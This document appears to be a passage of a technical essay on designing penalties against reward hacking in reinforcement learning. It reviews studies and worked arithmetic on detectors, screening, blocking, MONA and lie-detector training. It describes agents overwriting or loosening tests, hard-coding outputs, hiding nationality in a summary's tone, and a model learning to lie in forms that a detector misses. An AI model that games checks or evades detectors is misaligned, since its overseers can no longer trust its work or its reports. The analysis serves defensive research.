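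In *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, Holmes and Chi (2025) get the step rewards from a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. They train it to predict the return of each episode in a fixed set. The transformer uses attention weights to combine information from different steps. To calculate a step's reward, they set the weights for all other steps in the final prediction to zero and use the remaining prediction as the reward. They store these rewards in a table of states and acts, and a new agent receives the reward of the closest entry as it trains.

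The method needs no further interaction with the environment, and some datasets held as few as 100 episodes of random actions. Holmes and Chi tested the method on tasks such as balancing a pole and controlling simulated walking robots, with the whole reward moved to the end of each episode. Learning improved, and in some cases came close to training with immediate rewards.

The method has a serious drawback for penalties because its step rewards do not have to add up to the return, or even come close, so the break-even calculation no longer applies. If the method shrinks the penalty for editing a test more than the reward for passing it, the shortcut is worth taking again. Holmes and Chi say that only the practical results justify the method. Data from an agent acting at random are also a poor source, because the agent may never find the shortcut, and finding the closest stored state is far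 harder for a coding session than for a pole on a cart. Attention-Based Credit, a related method that Holmes and Chi describe, suits language models better. It uses the attention weights of a reward model trained on human judgements to spread a final score over individual tokens.

### How a learned penalty wears off

A penalty that has worked can also stop working. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studies this in DQN, which trains on a buffer of past experience. Once the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing examples of it. The old examples drop out of the buffer, and later updates can change the network's estimates for those states. Eventually the agent returns to them, suffers the catastrophe and learns to avoid it again. A large negative reward does not prevent this cycle. Neither does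 keeping every past experience, because the bad examples become an ever smaller share of the data.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the cycle with a game in which an agent on a hill earns more for standing higher but dies if it steps off the edge. It only has to turn back before the top. DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it came to always move right, over the edge. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it eventually failed at a constant rate.

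The coding agent could soon run out of penalised examples. Suppose the shortcut has fallen to 0.1% of rollouts and the detector catches one in ten. A buffer of the last 10,000 rollouts then contains one penalised example on average. GRPO normally keeps no buffer, so the examples disappear from its updates as soon as the agent stops producing them. If unrelated training then makes the shortcut a little more likely, there is a 53% chance that the first six instances all escape detection and earn full reward. These experiments used small Q-learning networks, which may well forget faster than large language models, so they do not show how fast a language model would relapse.

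### A model that predicts danger

To stop the cycle, Lipton and colleagues added a second network, which they call a fear model. It estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm files the states within that radius in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. It trains the fear model on equal numbers from each. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep all of them, so the fear model does not forget. The learner's target then becomes

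r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where F is the predicted danger and λ is the size of the penalty. The agent loses something for every step into danger, even when no catastrophe follows. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero, because large values trained more stably that way.

On the hill, with a radius of 5 and λ at 40, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, a radius of 5 gave mixed results. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked better. If the coding agent's tampering depends on a plan the agent makes 50 steps earlier, a radius of 5 would not reach back to that decision.

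The fear model raised the score in all three Atari games tested. It also reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent was accepting deaths in exchange for points. Here, λ was probably too small to reach the break-even penalty, given the points available.

They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, the fear penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 40 and ε at 1%, the bound is 0.4, a large part of the available reward. The guarantee is therefore useful only if good behaviour rarely enters the danger zone. For example, honest programmers also open test files, and a fear model with a wide radius might penalise them for doing so.

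The total penalty also depends on how long the agent stays in danger. Twenty steps at F = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 add up to a penalty of 5, while two such steps add up to 0.5. Redistribution avoids this because it penalises changes in the forecast instead of its level. A fear model is also a learned detector, so the agent may find dangerous states that the model scores as safe, a problem that a later section covers.

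### Replaying rare cases

A simpler way to prevent forgetting is to put some of the old penalised rollouts into every batch. If p is the agent's current probability of taking the shortcut, a replayed example used without importance weights pushes p down with a strength proportional to 1 − p, while a rollout sampled from the agent does so with an average strength proportional to p(1 − p). When p is 0.1%, the replayed example pushes a thousand times as hard. Replay therefore keeps suppressing the shortcut after the agent has stopped using it, but the push doesn't fade on its own, and it may also make harmless text that resembles the shortcut less likely. A designer would do well to replay only a few penalised rollouts, together with honest solutions to the same tasks.

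Lipton and colleagues tried a version of this by sampling catastrophic states more often when updating the DQN, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about the danger zone around a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself. For the coding agent, this suggests also replaying the steps that led up to the tampering.

A designer with a simulator can produce rare cases on demand. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, consider events such as a broken network link, which occur with a small probability ε whatever the agent does. They raise the probability in the simulator to ε̂ and correct for the change with importance weights. A transition in which the event occurs gets weight ε/ε̂, and every other transition gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). Their algorithm also adjusts ε̂ as it learns, so that it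 samples rare events in proportion to their contribution to the value of each state.

One test of the method used a simulated network connecting ten North American cities. Each link fails about once in four years, but the algorithm settled on simulating a failure every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value converged faster and was less noisy than ordinary TD's. On small random problems with an event probability of 0.001, the method was more accurate than TD even when TD received 2,300 times as many transitions.

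Random reviews fit this model well because the choice of rollouts to review doesn't depend on what the agent did. Suppose a review always finds the shortcut, reviewers read 1% of rollouts, and P is 125. If the designer has half the rollouts reviewed instead, the weight is 0.02 and the weighted penalty is 2.5. The average penalty is still 1.25 per shortcut, but the number of shortcuts needed for it to clearly outweigh the gain falls from 1,584 to 16. Paying people to do fifty times as many reviews would be unaffordable, but the extra reviews cost little on practice tasks where software can check the true answer, as in the Countdown puzzles.

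The method applies to outside events, so it does not cover the shortcut, which is the agent's choice. Frank and colleagues also assume that the true rate is known, and they only estimate the value of a fixed policy and do not improve it. The designer can, however, increase the share of tasks that offer an opportunity for the shortcut, such as those with a writable test file. This gives the detector more to catch, but an agent that trains mostly on such tasks may become too cautious on others.

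### Simulating the consequences

All of these techniques act only after something has gone wrong. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The paper addresses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings supply the reward. A person who rates a chatbot's shopping advice on the spot is rating a guess about how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can make that guess too optimistic, and the person is disappointed only after giving the rating.

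In this method, a user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model acting as a world model then simulates what happens, such as whether the television has the resolution the user wanted. An evaluator rates the conversation given that outcome, and the chatbot is trained on the ratings. Language models played both the user and the evaluator in training.

In ordinary feedback, the rating depends on what the user believes after the conversation, which the chatbot can distort. In hindsight simulation, the rating depends on an outcome simulated by a world model that doesn't see the conversation. The world model may be wrong, but the chatbot can't bias it in its own favour, so in theory training gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead.

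In the shopping task, the chatbot sees a table of three products with their prices and features, and the user has to ask about them. A user who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did.

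Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and the regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

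The ratings before the outcome are almost identical, so a designer who relied on them would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The study used a convenient case, because one can tell from a product table whether the buyer will be disappointed. The equivalent for the coding agent would be to run the finished program through a simulated month of use before scoring it. This would catch bugs that ordinary use exposes, but it would catch no security holes unless someone in the simulation attacks the program. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for complex processes with many stages.

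### Leaving the future out of the update

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) removes the reward for setting up a shortcut, instead of trying to penalise it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning credits an act with everything that follows. MONA credits it only with

r(immediate) + r(approval)

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the act will be later. The overseer looks ahead, but the update does not. In the formulas for delay, this corresponds to γ = 0, with a step usually being a whole turn or tool call.

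Suppose the coding agent writes a script at step 1 that makes the tests lenient, and is rewarded for passing them at step 40. Ordinary training credits the script with the gain of 0.625, so a penalty has to outweigh that. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't reinforce step 1, so no late penalty is needed to offset it. If the overseer rates the script's usefulness at 0.4 and an honest first step's at 0.5, training favours the honest step, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the script as cheating.

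MONA also blocks any late penalty from reaching the act, so subtracting 1,000 at step 41 would not change the update for step 1. This is a problem when the shortcut and its reward fall within the same step, as when the agent submits code that just lists the expected outputs. The gain then counts in full, and the break-even size of any later penalty, g/(qγ^d), is infinite. A detector must catch such a shortcut before the step is scored.

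Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness, and the code earned a reward for passing them. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

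In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training led the model to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not.

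The third was a grid game in which an agent should push one block into a hole but can obstruct a camera and score twice. The researchers varied the horizon, which is the number of future steps included in the update. Longer horizons made cheating more likely. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating. A designer can therefore use a horizon of several steps as a compromise.

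It is unclear how much of the first result is due to MONA. Podcast host Daniel Filan pointed out to David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, that nothing in MONA's first step favours thorough tests over trivial ones if both are equally correct. Lindner replied that the language model scoring the tests probably had some preference for thorough ones, and that this was probably the main reason trivial tests did not appear. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He argued that human overseers would have a similar bias against odd-looking steps, which is plausible but relies heavily on their instincts. Lindner also said that the model sometimes hard-coded the expected outputs under both methods, and that the team used an immediate penalty for long code to prevent this.

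Filan raised a further objection, which he credits to Richard Ngo. An overseer approves an act based on where they imagine it will lead, so an agent might learn to take steps that the overseer wrongly expects to turn out well.

Farquhar and colleagues found that basing approval on real or simulated outcomes can bring the cheating back. In the loan task, they scored each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the fixed copy responded to that tone. They see the same danger in the hindsight feedback of Liang and colleagues. That method addresses flattering answers, which are a shortcut within one step, but it lets outcomes back into the reward and so restores the incentive for schemes that span several steps.

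This limits how a designer using MONA can respond when a harmful step is discovered late. Changing the step's approval score to reflect its outcome would restore the link between later outcomes and earlier rewards that MONA removes. Teaching the overseer to recognise that kind of step in future is safer, provided the overseer still judges whether the plan makes sense and not how it turned out.

An agent trained with MONA performs worse because it will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and the monitor cannot be trusted to find them all.

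## Choosing the form: subtract, leave out, block or constrain

When a detector flags a rollout before the update, the designer can subtract from the reward, leave the rollout out of training (screening), block the act before it takes effect, or let an automatic rule raise the penalty until flags become rare enough. Sometimes it is easier to make the shortcut less rewarding to begin with.

### Fixed and graded penalties

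Most detectors produce a score from 0 to 1. A fixed penalty subtracts P whenever the score passes a threshold. A graded penalty subtracts P times the score, so almost every rollout loses something. For a graded penalty, average scores replace the detection and false-alarm rates in the break-even formula:

P > g / (average score for shortcuts − average score for honest work)

A graded penalty is attractive because it is never sparse. A shortcut that scores just below the threshold still loses some reward, so learning depends less on whether the detector happens to flag it. But a graded penalty also reduces the reward for honest attempts. Suppose a detector gives the coding agent's shortcuts an average score of 0.6 and its honest attempts 0.3. The break-even penalty is then 2.08, which leaves honest attempts with an average reward of −0.25. If a threshold on the same detector flags half the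 shortcuts and 5% of honest attempts, the break-even penalty is 1.39 and honest attempts still average 0.31.

Wong and colleagues compared graded penalties, fixed penalties and screening in their coding setting. With the probe and judge runs pooled, fewer runs hacked or collapsed under the forms that gave the learner more signal from the detector. The exception was the graded penalty at double weight, under which 40% of runs collapsed.

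In one collapse, the detector penalised the model steadily for about 250 steps, and nearly everything it flagged was a false alarm. In groups where every attempt failed, worthless answers that escaped the detector scored best, and GRPO reinforced them. Collapsed models submitted a line that printed "Hello, world!", pages of blank lines, or gibberish.

Lowering the weight avoids the collapse, but light penalties did not prevent hacking. So a fixed penalty is the safer default, unless honest work reliably scores close to zero.

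### Leaving flagged rollouts out

Screening appeals to designers who don't trust their detector enough to penalise what it flags. The next table compares screening with a penalty of 1 in the usual group of sixteen, where eight attempts take the shortcut and three of the eight honest attempts pass. Both columns give the total push toward the shortcut when the algorithm subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

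| Shortcuts caught, out of eight | Penalty of 1 | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | +2.0 | +2.33 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +1.67 |
| 7 | −1.0 | +0.56 |
| 8 | −1.5 | 0 |

Screening never pushes the agent away from the shortcut. It removes the reward for the shortcuts it catches, but the others still earn 1 and still beat the average honest attempt. On average, screening multiplies the push toward the shortcut by

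(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

where q is the detection rate and p is the probability that the agent takes the shortcut. With q at 0.9, the push falls to about 10% of its usual strength when p is 1%, but only to 53% when p is 90%. So screening can delay a rare shortcut considerably, and it does much less against one that has already spread.

False alarms do less harm under screening. If they fall equally on good and bad code, the average reward for the remaining honest work doesn't change, and giving up never becomes the better option. When one of sixteen honest successes is wrongly flagged, a normalised penalty makes that false alarm dominate the update, whereas screening removes it and leaves fifteen equal rewards, which produce no update. Screening also discards data, and Wong and colleagues note that heavy screening leaves some groups with too few rollouts to learn from, which shrinks the effective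 batch.

Their most surprising result was that four of ten runs screened with perfect labels still ended in hacking, even though every hack was left out of the updates. This happened because they counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the test function *and* failed the real tests. Answers that overwrote the function but also solved the problem stayed in training, as did failed attempts to overwrite it.

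Suppose eight of the coding agent's rollouts in a group overwrite the tests, and three of those also contain a correct program. Perfect screening removes the other five. The remaining three all earn 1, while the eight honest attempts average 0.375, so the group pushes the agent toward overwriting by 1.36. A penalty of 1 on the same five rollouts would reduce the push to zero, and a larger one would reverse it. A designer who screens should therefore flag every rollout that overwrites the tests, even if its program is correct.

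Wong and colleagues recommend screening when using a probe, mainly because screening stopped the model from shifting the internal activations that the probe reads (see the next section). Screening gave no benefit with a judge. They also recommend a loose threshold, which catches attempted hacks as well as successful ones.

They tested this advice in their medical setting, along with easier questions and a more capable model for the judge. The loose threshold raised the probe's detection rate on test data from 18% to 75%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 48%, so a penalty would have hit nearly half of the acceptable answers. Screening cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. The original probe had not reduced hacking. The improved judge, used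 with a penalty, cut hacking by 23.2 points without reducing performance.

The results for biographies were more mixed. The improved judge almost eliminated made-up detail, but the share of claims found to be true reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 in training without the loophole. The improved probe cut hacking by only 9 points, and with the probe, the easier subjects and the screening made the results slightly worse.

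Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also studies test overwriting and flattering medical answers, using Qwen3-4B, but reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking, though it too reports large differences between runs.

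### Stopping the act

A penalty discourages a harmful act only after it has happened, so if even one instance is unacceptable, the designer has to block the act. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something forbidden, the person substituted a safe act and the agent received a penalty. A classifier trained on those decisions then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

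The forbidden acts were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents did each of these more than 10,000 times. With blocking, they never did the forbidden act in Pong or Space Invaders, and they still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

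For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalised but not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything an agent could earn in an episode, yet the forbidden acts never stopped entirely. In Pong the cause was forgetting, which Lipton and colleagues also describe. A trained agent that kept learning attempted the forbidden move 0.012 times per episode. Freezing its network reduced the figure to 0.003, and also making it always choose its most likely act reduced it to zero. A block that stays in place works even if the agent forgets.

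In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the easy first level. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote, a position the classifier failed to recognise. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

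A block that misses some attempts has the same weakness as screening. If the coding agent falls back on an honest attempt whenever the software blocks an edit to the tests, it still gains (1 − q)g on average by trying the shortcut. To make this average gain negative, the designer has to add a penalty larger than g(1 − q)/q. The next table shows how much of the 0.625 gain remains under each approach while the shortcut is still rare.

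| What happens to a caught shortcut | Gain left at q = 0.1 | Gain left at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| Screening | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Block | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Block and penalty of 1 | 0.46 | −0.84 |

At a detection rate of 0.1 the choice hardly matters, and the designer would do better to improve the detector or raise the penalty.

Some blocks need no detector. Khalifa and colleagues advise keeping the files that check an answer read-only and separate from the files the model may edit. This completely prevents cheating by editing the checking files, though a model may cheat another way. One of their models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to cheat on about 60% of puzzles without touching the test file, by changing the target number in the solution file to one it could reach.

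Training a classifier to block requires examples, and rare acts make them expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time per observation × observations per forbidden act × forbidden acts needed

In Pong, at 0.8 seconds per frame and one example every 166 frames, collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the act, it came up only once in about 100,000 frames, and collecting the same number would have taken 110 days. If the coding agent takes its shortcut in one rollout in a thousand and a person needs a minute to read each rollout, collecting 120 examples would take 2,000 hours. Collecting them from a model that has already learned to cheat is much faster. Wong and colleagues built one of their probes this way, using three unmonitored runs that had ended in hacking.

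### When the decisive error came earlier

Saunders and colleagues tested only acts that an overseer can prevent at the last moment. They point out that an agent about to lose a point in Pong can often no longer prevent the loss, because its critical mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. To block that mistake, the overseer would have to understand the game well enough to foresee that loss.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) illustrate this with a chain of states, s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ, in which every available act leads to the next state and the last state is a catastrophe. Blocking an act at the second-to-last state doesn't help, because the other acts there also lead to the catastrophe. The designer has to block the act that leads to s₁. For the coding agent, that act might be publishing an access key in a public log at step 3, long before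 anyone uses the key.

Their own method stores each known catastrophic action in a table with the state in which the agent took it. When the agent next reaches that state, the algorithm sets the action's probability to zero and rescales the probabilities of the others. Several agents can share the table, so an action that proves catastrophic for one is blocked for all of them. In a simple test environment, the method produced fewer catastrophes and higher returns than PPO and several algorithms designed for safety.

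Shperberg and colleagues assume that someone tells the agent which act was the mistake. They suggest that a designer could find it by running a simulator backwards, or by having experts investigate, as they do after an aviation accident. The method suits findings that arrive weeks late, because a table entry works from the time it is added and doesn't require correcting an old update. But the table needs exact matches, and a language model almost never receives the same text twice. A designer would have to block a pattern, such as any command that writes to the test folder, or train a classifier that generalises, which brings back missed cases and false alarms.

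### A penalty that adjusts itself

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on how often the act may occur and lets an algorithm find the penalty. Each flagged rollout loses an amount λ, called the multiplier. After every batch, the algorithm updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(m − d))

where m is the share of rollouts that the detector flagged, d is the limit and η is a small step size. The penalty grows while flags exceed the limit and shrinks when they fall below it.

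The designer doesn't need to know the gain in advance, because λ keeps rising until the shortcut stops paying. For the coding agent at q = 0.1, that happens at λ = 6.25, the break-even penalty. But the algorithm limits the shortcuts it can measure. If the agent's true rate is p and there are no false alarms, the detector flags a share qp. The multiplier stops moving when qp = d, so the true rate settles at

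p = d / q

With a 1% limit on the measured rate, the agent ends up taking the shortcut in 2% of rollouts if the detector catches half of these cases, and in 10% if it catches one in ten. If it catches one in a hundred, the agent can take the shortcut every time without exceeding the limit. If the agent learns to evade the detector during training and q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the true rate rises from 2% to 10%, while the measured rate stays at 1% and the constraint appears to hold.

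False alarms change the result to p = (d − f)/(q − f). With a limit d of 1%, a detection rate q of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.5%, the true rate p settles at about 5%. If the false-alarm rate is above the limit, honest work alone triggers enough flags to exceed the limit. The multiplier then rises until the agent finds something to submit that the detector doesn't flag, and this work may be worthless.

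A designer who knows q can set the limit lower. To hold the true rate at 1% with q = 0.1, the limit has to be 0.1%. About 77% of 256-rollout batches would then contain no flag even with the flag rate at the limit, so λ would drift down most of the time and jump after each catch. A small η smooths out these changes but slows the penalty's response when the shortcut begins to spread. Late flags cause a similar problem because they describe an earlier policy, so λ can keep rising after the agent has stopped using the shortcut and keep falling after it has started again.

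Group normalisation caps the effect of any penalty, so at a low detection rate the multiplier λ could rise indefinitely without suppressing the shortcut. The algorithm should therefore apply λ after normalisation.

Shperberg and colleagues argue that constraints are poorly suited to mistakes that must never recur. A loose limit permits some repetition, and a very strict one can teach the agent to avoid mistakes by doing nothing. Constraints suit an act that is tolerable at a low rate, as long as the designer regularly measures the detection rate.

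### Making the shortcut less tempting

Khalifa and colleagues compared their penalties with four alternatives, using the same model and Countdown puzzles. Two were warnings in the prompt, a mild one against changing the test file and a stricter one which added that any attempt to do so would invalidate the solution. In the third, inoculation prompting, the designer tells the model during training that the loophole exists and how to use it, then removes that instruction afterwards in the hope that the model has learned to cheat only when told that it can. The fourth was to remove the cheats from the worked solutions beforehand, as in the control run described earlier.

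| Approach | Genuine solving during training | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict warning | Fell to zero | Knowledge of the loophole |
| Milder warning | Settled near 40% | Knowledge of the loophole |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered | Knowledge of the loophole |
| Penalty | Recovered and kept improving | A tamper detector on every rollout |
| Clean starting data | Reached about 78% | An exact check of each worked solution, once |

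Every approach brought hacking below 20%, and the warnings did so faster than the penalties. The strict warning left a model that solved nothing, but a designer who looked only at the hacking rate might still have chosen it.

After inoculation prompting, the model cheated almost every time when given the training instruction and hardly at all without it. The method needs no detector, which makes it attractive when detection is rare, but the agent performs the act throughout training. That would be a bad idea if the act could reach a live server. Prompts that resemble the original instruction can also still trigger the habit, and a user could write one by accident.

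Clean data gave the best result and required the least ongoing work, since the designer checks a fixed set of solutions once. The usual filter is not enough because it keeps every solution that passes the tests, including the cheats. With sets of 2,000 solutions, three smaller models began hacking later when 5% were cheats than when 10% or 20% were, and in two of the three, hacking also levelled off at a lower rate. Clean data does not rule out hacking, though, since two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without any worked solutions discovered a hack by themselves.

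Making tasks easier discourages hacking by lowering the gain from it. If the coding agent's honest pass rate rises from three in eight to six in eight, the gain drops from 0.625 to 0.25, and the break-even penalty at q = 0.1 drops from 6.25 to 2.5. Wong and colleagues saw less hacking with easier problems. Among the runs that did hack, models trained on the easier set solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems, so at this scale, easier training did not reduce performance on harder work.

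Wong and colleagues tried partial credit, which leaves the tasks unchanged. They rewarded the model for the fraction of tests that its program passed. The rewards for the first hacks stood out less from the average, and hacking took hold slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant and the final rates were almost the same. Two of the partial-credit runs collapsed into answers that ran on until they hit the length limit, including one on a version of the task with no loophole.

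## Whether the penalty suppresses the behaviour or only its detection

When a detector flags fewer shortcuts as training goes on, the agent may be taking the shortcut less often, or it may have learned a form of the shortcut that the detector misses. Such evasion is in one respect worse for the designer than having no penalty, because the shortcut continues but the detector no longer reveals it.

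### Why a penalty might teach evasion

Training penalises only the shortcuts that the detector flags, and the learner has no other information about what its designers object to. Suppose the coding agent faces a detection rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 12.5, twice the break-even penalty.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always work honestly | 0.375 |
| Take the shortcut in any form | −0.25 |
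| Take the shortcut only in forms the detector misses | 1 |

Honest work now earns more than indiscriminate cheating, as the break-even formula predicts, but selective cheating earns more than either. A larger penalty lowers the reward for indiscriminate cheating and leaves the reward for selective cheating at 1, so it also increases the gain from telling the two kinds of shortcut apart.

Catching more shortcuts may not help, because each penalty also teaches the agent which ones get caught. If a designer stages tempting opportunities and penalises the agent every time it takes one, the agent may only learn to recognise staged opportunities, just as a driver ticketed by a speed camera may only learn where the camera is.

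The rule "take the shortcut when nobody will notice" earns more reward than "never take the shortcut", so training may not settle on the second rule just because it is simpler. Simplicity could well decide between two rules that earn the same reward, but reinforcement learners often learn exceptions that earn more. A chess program, for example, learns to protect its queen and also when to give it up.

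The boldest version of the argument is that an agent rewarded for many small undetected shortcuts will come to prefer serious misconduct whenever it is confident of escaping notice, even if it never gets the chance to act on that preference. The experiments below address the much narrower question of whether agents learn to evade particular detectors.

### What evasion requires

The reply to this argument is that a detector doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the agent cannot predict its mistakes. Suppose the shortcut comes in several forms, and the detector catches form *i* at a rate qᵢ. Form *i* then earns 1 − qᵢP on average. If every form has the same detection rate, no form earns more than another, and the only way to avoid the penalty is to stop taking the shortcut. If the rates differ, the penalty has to beat the gain for the form that the detector catches least often:

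P > g / (lowest qᵢ)

Suppose half the coding agent's shortcuts take a form that the detector catches 55% of the time, and the other half take a form it catches 5% of the time. The overall detection rate is 30%, so a penalty of 4 reduces the reward for a shortcut by 1.2 on average, almost twice the shortcut's advantage over honest work. But the first form earns −1.2 on average and the second earns 0.8, compared with 0.375 for honest work, so the second form spreads. As it replaces the first, the overall detection rate falls from 30% to 5% and the break-even penalty rises from 2.1 to 12.5. If the detector never catches the second form, no penalty is large enough to suppress it.

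Misses are least predictable when humans review randomly chosen rollouts, although a reviewer may still consistently overlook some kinds of shortcut in the rollouts they read. Automatic detectors check every rollout but miss the same kinds of shortcut each time, so the learner can find a pattern in what goes undetected.

To evade the penalty, the agent also has to find a form of the behaviour that goes undetected. A policy gradient can only reinforce acts that the agent has tried, so the agent won't learn an undetected form that it never samples. Whether a penalty suppresses the behaviour or leads to evasion therefore depends partly on how widely the agent explores.

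### Training with a lie detector

The clearest test is in Cundy and Gleave (2025), *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer, and a deceptive answer that the background facts directly contradict. In one example, a chatbot's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

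The study simulates two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie they don't recognise to the truth, and expensive ones recognise lies and reject them. A detector determines which answers the expensive reviewers see. The researchers trained this detector, a probe that reads the original model, on 5% of the examples. An undetected lie scores 2, a truthful answer scores 1, and a detected lie scores −1.

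The gain from lying is therefore 1, and the penalty for a detected lie is 3. If the detector catches a fraction q of lies, lying earns 2 − 3q on average, which is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth once q exceeds one third. The simulated reviewers choose with some randomness, and by the study's formula they prefer the truth to an undetected lie 27% of the time and to a detected lie 88% of the time. They therefore prefer the truth in most comparisons once the detector catches about 38% of lies. Even at its least sensitive, the detector caught about 35%, so in nearly every condition honesty should have earned at least as much as lying on average.

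Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the reviewers' choices to predict how well an answer would score, then used GRPO to train the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against it. When the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers. It became honest only when the detection rate was roughly twice the break-even rate. They also trained on the same data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the pre-written pairs of answers instead of answers the model generates. With DPO, the lie rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The next table gives results for three of the trained models on the same 100 questions.

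| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the training data | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In the second row, lies picked at random from the training data would receive an average reward of only 0.29, compared with 1 for the truth. The model still lied because almost all its lies scored below the detector's threshold, so they received close to the full reward of 2. This is evasion, since the penalty was easily large enough to deter the lies the detector had been tested on.

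Exploration seems to explain the difference between the two methods. GRPO generates several answers to each question and gets a score for each, so it can find which lies score well. DPO has one fixed pair of answers per question and mostly learns how often reviewers prefer lies overall. At a detection rate of 82%, the simulated reviewers would choose the lie in about 23% of pairs, close to the 15% that the model learned. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a reward model that more accurately predicted what the reviewers would accept, it generally lied more at the same detection rate.

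### Staying close to the original model

GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and this turned out to matter a great deal. The quantity that Cundy and Gleave's version maximises is

reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how much each unit of difference costs. For the policy that maximises this expression, the odds of one answer over another are

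odds in the reference model × e^(difference in reward / β)

Suppose the reference model is a million times more likely to tell the truth than to tell a lie that the detector would miss, and the lie earns 1 more unit of reward than the truth. The best policy tells the lie about 2% of the time when β is 0.1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 0.05. Halving β can therefore turn a mostly honest policy into a deceptive one, although the real thresholds depend on the scale of the reward model's scores.

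The experiments showed a similar pattern. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell toward zero as β increased. At very low β, the answers became more repetitive and less fluent. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had seen too few undetected lies to learn that they scored well.

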